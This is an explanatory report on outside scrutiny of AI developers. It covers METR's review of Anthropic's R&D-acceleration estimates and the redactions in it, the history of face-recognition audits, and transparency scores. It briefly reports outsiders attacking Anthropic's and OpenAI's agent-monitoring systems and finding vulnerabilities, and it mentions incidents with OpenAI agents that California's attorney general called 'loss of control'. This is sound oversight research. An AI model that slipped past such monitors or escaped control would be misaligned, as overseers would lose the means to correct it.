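Outsiders have also tested the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI with a Redwood colleague in the autumn. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

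### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

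METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible because 1.97 is less than 2, but readers would have drawn a different conclusion from "roughly 2". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

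No one could have found this discrepancy by testing Claude from outside. However, METR did not publish its review until 5 November, 16 weeks after the date on which the report assessed the models.

METR also ran its own 11-week study, which covered newer models. The study compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on a combined index of benchmark scores before and after October 2025. Progress was 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

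This doesn't settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace. If AI caused 70% of the extra progress, for example, its own contribution would be a factor of about 1.6:

1 + 0.7 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.63

At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives about 2.3. In informal polls and interviews, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive on average. This shows how far people's impressions can differ from measured progress.

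Readers can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what sped up Anthropic's AI R&D could help other developers go faster.

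The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, because METR has no product to sell and has disagreed with Anthropic before. But another research group couldn't repeat the study without similar access.

### Does disclosure change what companies do?

The best evidence that outsiders can check what a developer reports comes from face analysis software. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' systems on 1,270 photographs of politicians and published how often each system misidentified the person's gender. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two more companies.

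| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first study had improved a great deal, and all three did better than Amazon and Kairos, which weren't named in it. The comparison is imperfect because no one knows how Amazon and Kairos would have done in the first test, and the named companies could have tuned their systems to the published photographs. But the difference is large, and publicity is the most plausible explanation for much of it.

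Outsiders produced these results, and the fault they found was measurable and fairly easy to fix. When a developer writes its own report, it can choose to cover subjects that embarrass it less.

The average FMTI score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, on the same 100 questions. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues reported that developers each disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions during the process. Companies also published some facts for the first time in the 2025 edition, including measures to protect model weights.

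Companies will disclose more when someone asks them specific questions and publishes their scores. The effect may not last, though, since some companies withheld facts in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024. A company can also disclose a fact without acting on it, for example by reporting how much energy it used to train a model and then using just as much for the next one.

There is less evidence that disclosure makes frontier models safer. OpenAI changed its gpt-oss tests and Anthropic revised its 2025 risk report after private review, which shows that such review can improve a developer's work before publication. OpenAI brought in embedded assessors after months of bad publicity about incidents involving its agents, and said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House accord. Public knowledge of the incidents probably contributed to that decision, but competition with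 Anthropic, which had promised embedded evaluators first, may have contributed too.

Disclosure can also make companies more secretive. In the week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California sued the company, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control". The lawsuit might make OpenAI more careful with its agents, but it could also make other developers more reluctant to record their incidents or let outsiders investigate them. METR and Redwood were worried about this reaction when they edited their report.
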